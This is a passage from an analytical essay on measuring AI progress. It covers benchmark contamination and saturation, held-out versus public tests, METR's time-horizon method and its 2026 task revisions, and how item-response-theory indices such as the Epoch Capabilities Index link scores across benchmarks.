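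To compare two models fairly, the evaluator needs problems published after both models' training data cut-off dates. For a new model, that period may be very short. If a site yields 30 suitable problems a month and the newer model's data ended two months ago, the evaluator has only 60 problems. A score of 70% then has a standard error of about 6 points. The evaluator also has to trust the developer's stated cut-off date, and a new problem may closely resemble an old one.

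Changing difficulty creates a separate problem for comparisons over time. Suppose a model scores 70% on the spring problems and its successor scores 68% on the autumn ones. The successor is better if the older model would have scored 60% on the autumn problems, but worse if the older model would have scored 74%. The published scores are consistent with both possibilities, so someone has to run one of the models on both sets to find out which is true.

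LiveBench's makers deliberately change its difficulty, adding questions monthly and introducing harder versions of tasks so that the test can still distinguish between models as they improve, according to LLM Stats' *LiveBench 20241125*. They also publish all the questions, so each batch may enter training data the next time developers collect it. Scores from the same release can still be compared fairly because each release has fixed tasks and scoring rules, as Epoch AI's *live bench* points out. Every score should therefore be reported with the benchmark's release date. LLM Stats includes the date in the title of its leaderboard, which covers 14 models on the 25 November 2024 release.

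Adding new questions does not guarantee that a benchmark stays useful. Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench from its index in January 2026 and later stopped reporting new results for it. By November, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* labelled it a legacy test. Date windows prevent memorisation, but they don't help much once the best models can also solve nearly every new contest problem.

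### The case for and against held-out tests

Keeping questions or answers secret protects against contamination more directly than refreshing them. A developer cannot train on an answer key it has never seen, and with a closed test nobody has to trust a stated cut-off date. Secrecy does not prevent saturation, as FrontierMath Tier 4 showed.

Holding out only part of a test also lets the holder check for cheating. On that test, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, and Epoch AI found that five of them were among those it had kept from OpenAI. This model therefore showed no more sign of cheating than the later GPT-5.4 Pro. Eight problems are too few to prove much, but a fully public test would not have allowed the check.

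The main drawback of keeping a benchmark's answers private is that outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. CritPt's makers keep its answers private and grade responses on their own server. Ansari and colleagues had neither the official answers nor a record of which responses the server had marked wrong, so their physicists worked out the solutions themselves. They audited 56 of the 70 problems, repaired some and dropped two. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had officially scored 32.3%, got 87.5% on the remaining 54.

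Flawed questions explain little of this, since Sol already scored 82.6% on the 56 problems before any repairs. Most of the difference must come from how the two groups ran and marked the test. Possible causes include faulty marking and tool use. Artificial Analysis ran the original CritPt without tools, whereas the auditors allowed them on at least two of their other benchmarks. Without the official marks, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. On benchmarks with public answers, the same auditors could tell whether each failure they examined was due to the model, the marking or the question.

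However, publishing the answers does not guarantee that someone will check them soon. SWE-bench Verified was public for a year and a half before OpenAI reported its audit. The physics section of Humanity's Last Exam was also public, and Ansari and colleagues kept only 116 of its 202 questions. Fewer people may be checking private tests.

Readers of a held-out test's results also depend on the holder's judgement about corrections. In January 2026, Epoch AI found and fixed a faulty problem statement in Tier 4. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it re-ran the corrected problem only for models that had scored above 10%. This saved money and probably didn't change any scores, since weaker models were unlikely to solve the problem, but it gave those models no chance to gain the 2 points the problem is worth. Epoch AI disclosed the rule, but a less open organisation might not have.

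The holder may also have interests of its own. Half of the held-out weight in version 5 of the Intelligence Index comes from AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis writes, keeps, runs and scores itself. Another quarter comes from FrontierCode, whose maker, Cognition, sells coding software. Artificial Analysis publishes sample sets for both of its tests, and has calibrated the AA-Omniscience set so that models score about the same on the public and private questions. The samples let outsiders judge the quality of the questions, but not the marking of the private ones. Publishing a pass or fail for each private question would reveal little about the answers, and with those results for CritPt, the Yale auditors would have known which marks to dispute.

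## Does the measured pace of progress survive a change of tasks?

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It expresses that length in human working time, so it can add longer tasks when models outgrow the existing ones and still report results on the same scale. METR changed its tasks twice in 2026, so its figures show how well this works in practice.

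### How METR derives a time horizon

METR starts by paying people to do the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable times. The people don't know the project beforehand, so METR likens a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who knew the code well might need less time.

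The model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results, which METR set out in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). In a simplified form, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon on the same curve is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes.

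A model can reliably solve some tasks near its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the leading models' horizons against their release dates and calculates how long a doubling takes. In the paper that introduced the measure, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates. The exponential growth therefore comes from the test results and is not built into the method.

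### The January revision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, leaving 102 of the original tasks unchanged. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR also moved the tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops.

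METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the original suite. Some were no longer available, some needed too much work to run in the new software, and others had been too far behind the leaders at release to affect the trend. A benchmark's new results can thus become harder to compare with its earlier ones because companies withdraw old models.

The revision made progress look faster:

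| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is a weak test, because METR reused the original scores for models from before 2023. The second row compares the suites more directly. The doubling time is 21% shorter on the new suite, which means 26% more doublings a year. Because doublings compound, horizons grow about 4.6-fold a year on the old suite and 6.9-fold on the new one.

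The new figure of 131 days lies just inside the original 95% range of 129 to 211 days. This is only limited reassurance, because the range describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, counts 155 tasks and 1,707 test runs that appear in both releases. Because of this overlap, the two estimates should have been closer than two independent ones would be.

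### Converting old horizons into new ones

Bridge models, which have results on both versions, show what the revision did. METR's table gives both horizons for seven models, in minutes:

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
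| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The time horizons of the five newer models rose by about 23% on average (geometric mean), while those of the two GPT-4 versions fell by about 48%, so no single conversion factor fits both groups. Adding 23% to the earlier figure for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 would give 10.4 minutes, nearly three times the 3.6 minutes that METR measured.

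Even among the newer models, a conversion is only a rough guide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes on the original suite, and METR's table has no new figure for it. Applying the smallest and largest increases among the five newer models gives a range of 131 to 189 minutes.

This uneven shift makes progress look faster. Relative to the GPT-4 versions, the newer models' horizons grew by a factor of 1.23/0.52, or about 2.4. That adds 1.2 doublings over the same period, although none of these models had changed.

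The earliest and latest models in the table, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, came out 986 days apart. Measured between these two models alone, there were 5.7 doublings on the original suite, or one every 172 days, and 6.5 on the new suite, or one every 151 days. METR's fitted trend changed more than this because it also uses the models in between and because the set of models differs slightly between the two suites.

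METR considers the new suite an improvement and thinks its tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. If so, each doubling time may be correct for its own set of tasks, but neither is the pace of AI progress in general.

### Was it the tasks or the software?

METR ran three models with both sets of tasks in both kinds of software, which makes it possible to separate the two changes. The horizons are again in minutes:

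| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the old tasks in Vivaria, o3's horizon was about 10 times GPT-4o's. Changing only the tasks increased that ratio to about 19, changing only the software increased it to 13, and changing both increased it to about 24. The new tasks therefore caused most of the increase, and the new software added a little. These ratios are approximate because METR rounded some of the horizons to whole minutes.

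METR also tested two newer models on the old tasks. Moving to Inspect raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. Across all five models, horizons fell by about 6% on average, with no consistent shift up or down. But GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse in Inspect when METR compared their results task by task. For an individual model, the choice of software can matter as much as the choice of tasks.

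### A harder suite in November

The January suite also soon became too easy for the leading models. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, gave the 95% range for the model's 12-hour horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The data did little to limit the upper end because the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours and few that the model always failed. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

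Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's results on new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that horizons on tasks with checkable answers double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year.

The old and new suites share a scale because both measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, so in principle METR can add longer tasks without converting old scores. This works only if an hour of human time represents the same difficulty for AI in both suites, and if the human times are accurate. Faisal reports that most of the times in the new suite are estimates. METR's analysis of the earlier suite suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single person's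 measured time.

Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a shared bias does not. If METR's staff consistently overestimated the length of the longest tasks by 50%, a reported horizon of 30 hours would really be 20 hours.

Combining horizons from the two suites in a single series would be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6's range on the January suite, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the reported pace. The new tasks may also be harder or easier than old tasks of the same length.

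Changing the tasks also makes forecasts hard to check. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised it to more than 100 hours for the kind of tasks then in METR's suite. The November suite contains different tasks, so its results cannot show which forecast was better.

The reported pace is easier to compare with earlier estimates than the horizons are. The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is almost the same as the original suite's figure for models since 2024 and somewhat longer than the January suite's 89 days. This is only a rough check because the periods differ, but all three suites show horizons recently growing at least tenfold a year.

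There may be a limit to how far METR can extend the scale. Cotra notes that people can divide a month-long software project into parts and work on them in parallel, which is hard to do with a one-hour bug fix. METR already excludes tasks that split easily into independent pieces, so solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If most very long projects are really collections of shorter tasks, an AI with an 80-hour horizon may need little more than good organisation to reach a 500-hour one.

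### How much depends on the analysis?

METR's March note on modelling assumptions shows how fragile the newest horizon estimates on the January suite were. That month, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had penalised steep curves and so made all the curves too shallow. The mistake had raised strong models' horizons, by up to 20% for recent models, and tended to lower weak models' horizons, which made progress look slightly faster. The January doubling times predate the correction.

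The logistic curve METR uses can also give a lower score to a model that does strictly better. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve can cross 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

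A few tasks can also have a large effect. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that were public cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on the handful of AI-research tasks in RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. In 2025, when the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range, according to *How to game the METR plot*. The topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

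Errors in the human times are harder to correct. When those times are noisy, the tasks rated longest are likely to include many whose lengths METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40% with the usual logistic curve, but by only 3–6% when all models shared the same slope. METR thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

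Such errors affect the doubling time much less than they affect a single horizon, because

doubling time = days between releases / log₂(new horizon / old horizon)

If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. An error in only the newest horizon has a limited effect on it over a long period. From GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, horizons doubled about every 138 days. Replacing the 12 hours with 7 hours 38 minutes, one of METR's corrected values, lowers the newest horizon by 36% but lengthens the doubling time by only 9%, to 151 days.

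The same error matters far more over short periods. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and came out two and a half months before Claude Opus 4.6. If the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, the implied doubling time is two months, but if it is 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time is four months. Two successive models are therefore a poor basis for claiming that progress has sped up.

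A later check supports this distinction between horizons and pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on 29 November, allowed for uncertain human times, failed human attempts and tasks that no person had completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, whereas METR's correction for noise lowered them.

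ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the measured pace. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than if the people who did the easier tasks had done them too. Correcting for this would lengthen the time estimates for harder tasks and make progress look faster. The check also used the same tasks throughout and varied how human times were treated, so it doesn't rule out another shift like January's.

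Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of its human time. They fitted a flexible curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. On all 12 measures they used, their estimates predicted results on task families left out of the fitting better than METR's approach did.

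The improvement was largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which include GPT-4. This may help explain why the January revision changed the horizons of the GPT-4 versions so much. When a curve has the wrong shape, the point where it crosses 50% depends partly on which other task lengths are in the suite. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincided, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. But they warn that among longer tasks, difficulty could rise more slowly or more steeply with human time, so a doubling on the November suite may represent a different gain in ability from an earlier doubling.

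The 80% horizons are less certain than the 50% ones. METR (2026) cautioned in January that both come from the same two-parameter curve, so the two are not independent estimates. Doing better on long tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% figures are about ten times too high because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. However, the alternative curves METR tried often raised the 80% horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian's model, which allows for this variation, gave nearly the same curves as METR's approach for the strongest models.

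Moss also argues that the data cannot show whether growth is exponential or follows another path. The doubling times get shorter the later the period starts, which suggests acceleration, but the later periods also contain fewer models. The measured pace depends even more on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the human testers. On METR's data, this horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Much of that speed may come from the definition, because a small improvement in the model can greatly shift the point where its sloping reliability curve crosses the testers' curve.

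Fast growth on software tasks with checkable answers is well supported, since every suite gives a doubling time of less than six months for models since 2023. Estimates of a leading model's horizon are much less certain and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even a small error in the pace matters for forecasts, because a doubling time 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months would mean growth of about 8-fold or 13-fold a year instead of 10-fold.

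### Tasks that need judgment

The evidence that models improve at the same pace on other kinds of work is weaker. METR's November update includes tasks without a clear right answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

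Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas all models had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has so few tasks of this kind that it can say models have improved but can hardly estimate a doubling time.

A plausible reason for the difference is that developers can train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

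AI companies' internal data show a large gap between benchmark tasks and everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these data with a time horizon extrapolated from METR's chart using the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

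Much of that gap probably comes from the extrapolation. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes on METR's tasks. If the best models' 80% horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from there, it would have reached about four hours by 1 September, which is about 20 times OpenAI's figure rather than 133 times.

A 20-fold gap is still large, but differences between employees' requests and METR's tasks could explain it. The requests are often vague, depend on knowledge of the company's systems, and may include some that no model could complete. These differences alone might lower the starting point for everyday work without slowing its rate of improvement. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. Four months of data from one company can't establish a separate trend, but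 they are a good reason not to assume that horizons for everyday work also double every 3.6 months.

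## Can scores from different benchmarks be put on one scale?

Most benchmarks have no outside unit like the human working time behind METR's horizons. So if one model scores 60% on one test and another model scores 30% on a different test, a reader can't tell which model is better. To compare the models, an evaluator needs bridge models that took both tests. With enough bridge models, item response theory can place many tests and models on one scale.

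### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, applied it to about 200 AI models and 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI maintains an up-to-date version of their method, called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The method gives each model one number, its capability *C*. It gives each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The score it expects is

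expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a more capable model should score higher.

The slope controls how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, with a slope of 0.21, the expected score rises from 25% for a model with a capability of 140 to 72% for a model at 150. On WeirdML, a coding test with a slope of 0.08, it rises only from 39% to 59%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty, but it is useful over a narrower range of capability. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

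Test results alone cannot determine this scale's zero point or unit. Capability and difficulty enter the formula only as the difference *C* − *D*, so adding 10 to all of them changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the zero point and unit by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that GPT-5 stood at 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale. So although 150 is 15% more than 130, it would be meaningless to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

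### A worked example

Suppose an old model, P, took only test A, and a new model, R, took only the harder test B. A bridge model, Q, took both. Test A has a difficulty of 0, and both tests have a slope of 1. Turning the formula round gives the capability that corresponds to a score *s*:

*C* = *D* + ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))/α

| Model | Test A | Test B | Capability | Capability if Q had scored 98% on A |
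|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | not taken | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 95% | 50% | 3 | 3.9 |
| R | not taken | 88% | 5 | 5.9 |

Scores on test A put P's capability at 1 and Q's at 3. Q scored 50% on test B, so that test's difficulty must equal Q's capability, 3. R scored 88% on test B, which puts its capability 2 units above the test's difficulty, at 5. R is therefore 4 units above P, although the two never took the same test.

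The last column shows the weak point, which is that R's capability depends on Q's score on test A, a test R never took. If Q had scored 98% on it instead of 95%, test B would look harder and R's capability would be about 0.9 higher. A three-point error in the middle of the range, 53% instead of 50%, would have moved R by only 0.12.

Chance errors in estimated capability also grow near the ceiling. For a score *s* on a test with *n* questions and slope α, the standard error of the estimated capability is about 1/(α√(*ns*(1 − *s*))). With 200 questions and a slope of 1, that is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.32 at 95%, even though the standard error of the score itself falls from 3.5 percentage points to 1.5. *A benchmark is a sensor* finds a similar pattern in a simplified model of FrontierMath Tier 4, where a score of 50% on the private problems corresponds to a capability of 161.6 ± 0.75 on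 Epoch AI's scale and a score of 95% to 176 ± 4.

Using several bridge models averages out errors that differ from model to model, but not an error they share. If test A's questions had leaked into the training data of every bridge model, all of them would score too high on A. Test B would then look harder than it is, and the estimate of R's ability could be too high. So contamination of an old benchmark can raise the estimates of new models that nobody tested on it.

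Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together rather than in steps like these, so each link depends on many results. It also uses scores from developers' own reports, which may be selective, and balances them with its own tests and independent leaderboards that publish every result.

### Why a score changes when the model does not

In the example, R's capability value rose because of another model's result. The same can happen in the real index. Epoch AI refits everything together when it adds models or results, so a model's value may shift slightly even when it has no new data.

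The two anchor models can cause such shifts too. If *S* and *G* are the raw estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, a model with raw capability *C* has a published value of

130 + 20 × (*C* − *S*)/(*G* − *S*)

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on 23 October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart. Suppose new results for GPT-5 raised its raw estimate enough to widen the gap *G* − *S* by 5%, while the other raw estimates stayed the same. Fable 5.1's score would then fall to 130 + 36/1.05, or about 164. A reader who saw 166 on one page and 164 on another could not conclude that Anthropic had changed the model, or even that anyone had retested it.

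A single score also depends on the mix of benchmarks, and it cannot show that a model is better at some subjects than others. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models tend to score above their general index value on software engineering and below it on mathematics. Adding more programming tests to the index would therefore tend to raise Claude models' values. The gap in mathematics was small for the latest models in the study, at most 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

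In November 2026, Epoch AI also changed its statistical method to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and a direct way to compare two models (Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new method produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. Epoch AI publishes the average of those values and an interval that contains the true value with 90% probability, if the method's assumptions hold.

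Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that values for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about 1 point on average. The larger change is that Epoch AI can now state how likely one model is to be better than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance for Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. In October, Astra tied with Opus 5.5 at 169 and led Fable 5.1 by 3 points.

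If the 3-point lead still roughly holds and the errors are close to normal, the 99% chance implies a standard error of about 1.3 points for the gap. A 1-point lead would mean about a 78% chance that the leading model is truly ahead, and a 2-point lead about 94%. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, which is 5 points above Astra and well outside this range of small leads.

But the probabilities only cover uncertainty within the method, not doubts about the choice of benchmarks or the logistic formula. On the Intelligence Index, which uses a different mix of tests, Opus 5.5 was one point ahead of Astra in October. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) reports that even Anthropic's internal index, which resembles Epoch AI's, gives Fable 5.2 a different value, 179.4.

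Epoch AI fixes the scores of its two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, by definition, so those scores have no uncertainty. The uncertainty interval for any other model describes its position relative to these two.

### The problem of perfect scores

The formula reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so Epoch AI clips scores, counting any above 99.9% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises the new method because its results depend on this choice.

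Epoch AI now models the scatter of scores with a beta distribution, in which the weight of a result depends partly on the logarithm of 1 − *s*, where *s* is the score. This logarithm falls without limit as *s* approaches 1, so the point at which Epoch AI clips high scores affects how much a perfect score counts. For example, suppose scores near 50% on a benchmark typically vary by 10 points, which is the typical value Epoch AI assumes before it sees the data. A perfect score on that benchmark is evidence that the model's expected score is 98% rather than 95%. That evidence would be about five times stronger if Epoch AI clipped scores at 99.99% instead of 99.9%.

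Neither limit is obviously right. A model that solves all 30 problems on a small test may have a true success rate of 95%, since a model with that rate would get a perfect score about one time in five. A perfect score on a test with 1,000 questions is much stronger evidence of near-perfect ability, but the rule clips both scores to the same value.

One perfect score among many results should have a limited effect, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. But the strongest models have the most perfect scores, so the problem is worst for the comparisons that attract the most attention. The average change of 1 point compares the old method with the new one, so it does not measure the effect of choosing a different clipping rule. Epoch AI could show that effect by publishing the index under several clipping limits.

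### Chain-linking and fixed anchors

Statistics agencies face a similar problem with price indices, because the products on sale keep changing. Their traditional solution is chain-linking. From one month to the next, they compare the prices of only those products on sale in both months, then multiply the monthly changes together to form one long series.

An evaluator can link benchmark versions in the same way, with bridge models in place of the continuing products. Five models had scores on both versions 4.1.1 and 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, and they scored an average of 14 points lower on 4.3. A simple chain would therefore add 14 points to every version 4.3 score to put it on the August scale.

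This can fail badly, as it does at the next link, between version 4.3 and version 5, where GPT-6 Astra gained 4 points and GLM-5.3 lost at least 10. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 5. Using Astra as the bridge model converts that score to 54 on version 4.3 and 68 on the August scale. Using GLM-5.3 instead converts it to at least 82 on the August scale. A single shift cannot convert scores across a revision that raises strong models' scores and lowers weak models' scores. A single conversion factor failed for METR's January revision for the same reason.

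Item response theory handles differences in difficulty better than chain-linking, because it allows for the fact that a harder test can lower weak models' expected scores more than strong models' scores. Chain-linking also accumulates errors. If each link has an independent error of 2 points, four links have a combined error of about 4 points.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a third method, fixed-anchor equating, to measure how the price of AI has changed. Zhu first estimates the difficulty and slope of ten anchor benchmarks, which have scores for both older and newer models and still separate the newer ones. Zhu then holds these values fixed while placing the other benchmarks on the same scale, so a recent benchmark with few results cannot distort the link between older and newer models. However, any defect in an anchor affects the whole scale.

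Any continuous index, including the Progress Index that Artificial Analysis launched in October, must either let new data revise old values or keep those values fixed. Revision lets the index incorporate everything its makers learn, but a figure quoted in the spring may no longer hold in the autumn. Readers can rely on fixed values not to change, but any mistakes in them also remain. Keeping dated copies of a revisable index gives readers most of both advantages.

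### Are the units equal?

All these methods aim to show which of two models is better and by how much. Lewis argues that none of them can show by how much. Claims that progress is speeding up, or that one release was a bigger step than another, require a scale on which each unit always stands for the same amount of capability. Lewis argues that AI has no such scale and that the available measures support little more than a ranking.

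The disagreement has practical consequences. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation held throughout, the two scales would look like this:

| Epoch Capabilities Index | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, as a multiple of the first | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

The steps are equal on the index, but in hours of work the last step is three times as large as all the earlier ones combined. A model series that gained 10 points a year would therefore be making steady progress on the index and rapidly accelerating progress in hours of work. Both measures rank the models in the same order, so the ranking can't be used to decide which description is right.

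Lewis thinks treating the time horizon as a direct measure of capability leads to absurd results. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice as long as Claude Opus 4.5's, so by that measure one update added more capability than all previous AI research. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so exponential growth in the horizon may reflect ordinary growth in ability.

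According to Lewis, another weakness of the index is that the logistic formula determines the size of its units. With a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% takes one unit of capability, and going from 88% to 98% takes nearly two. If scores rose in a straight line with capability up to a ceiling, going from 88% to 98% would take less than half as much capability as going from 27% to 50%. Lewis notes that a straight-line version in the original paper fitted the data about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve.

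Lewis considers this a minor problem, though, because it mostly affects small gaps. A model near the ceiling on one benchmark is usually in the middle of the range on another, where the two formulas nearly agree. Replacing the index values with ranks changes the overall results little, with a correlation of about 0.97.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape and differs only in position and steepness. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the data would determine only the order of the models. The data are also limited. Lewis points out that a good human test may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people, whereas Epoch AI has around 50 benchmarks and about 200 models, with no results for most model-benchmark pairs.

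Benchmark makers also write tests to separate the current leading models, so the scale changes along with what it measures. Even if all the statistical assumptions held, the units would measure success at answering benchmark questions, and Lewis sees no reason why equal gains on them should be equal gains in general ability.

Epoch AI, by contrast, describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. This is an incomplete reply to Lewis, because "impressive" is as hard to measure as capability.

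A better reply comes from the formula itself. A gain of 10 points multiplies a model's odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by the same factor wherever the model starts, about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML. The units are equal in that sense, and this can be tested. If real models' odds on ARC-AGI rose far more between 140 and 150 than between 150 and 160, the formula would be wrong for that benchmark. This reply doesn't answer Lewis's last objection, since it still concerns benchmark questions, but it is enough for someone who wants to predict benchmark results.

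Comparing successive GPT models shows a limit to how far the scale's units can be trusted. In Ho and colleagues' framework, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may be twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step feel smaller, or that sparse data had made the estimates for the oldest models unreliable. Lewis replies that the sizes of the steps come from the modelling assumptions. These models share so few tests that there is little evidence for choosing between the explanations.

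Some questions about gaps between models can be answered without equal units. On a cybersecurity version of the index, the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart therefore put it six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change that estimate, because it depends only on the order of the models and their release dates. The estimate could still be wrong, because some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

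### A test with prices

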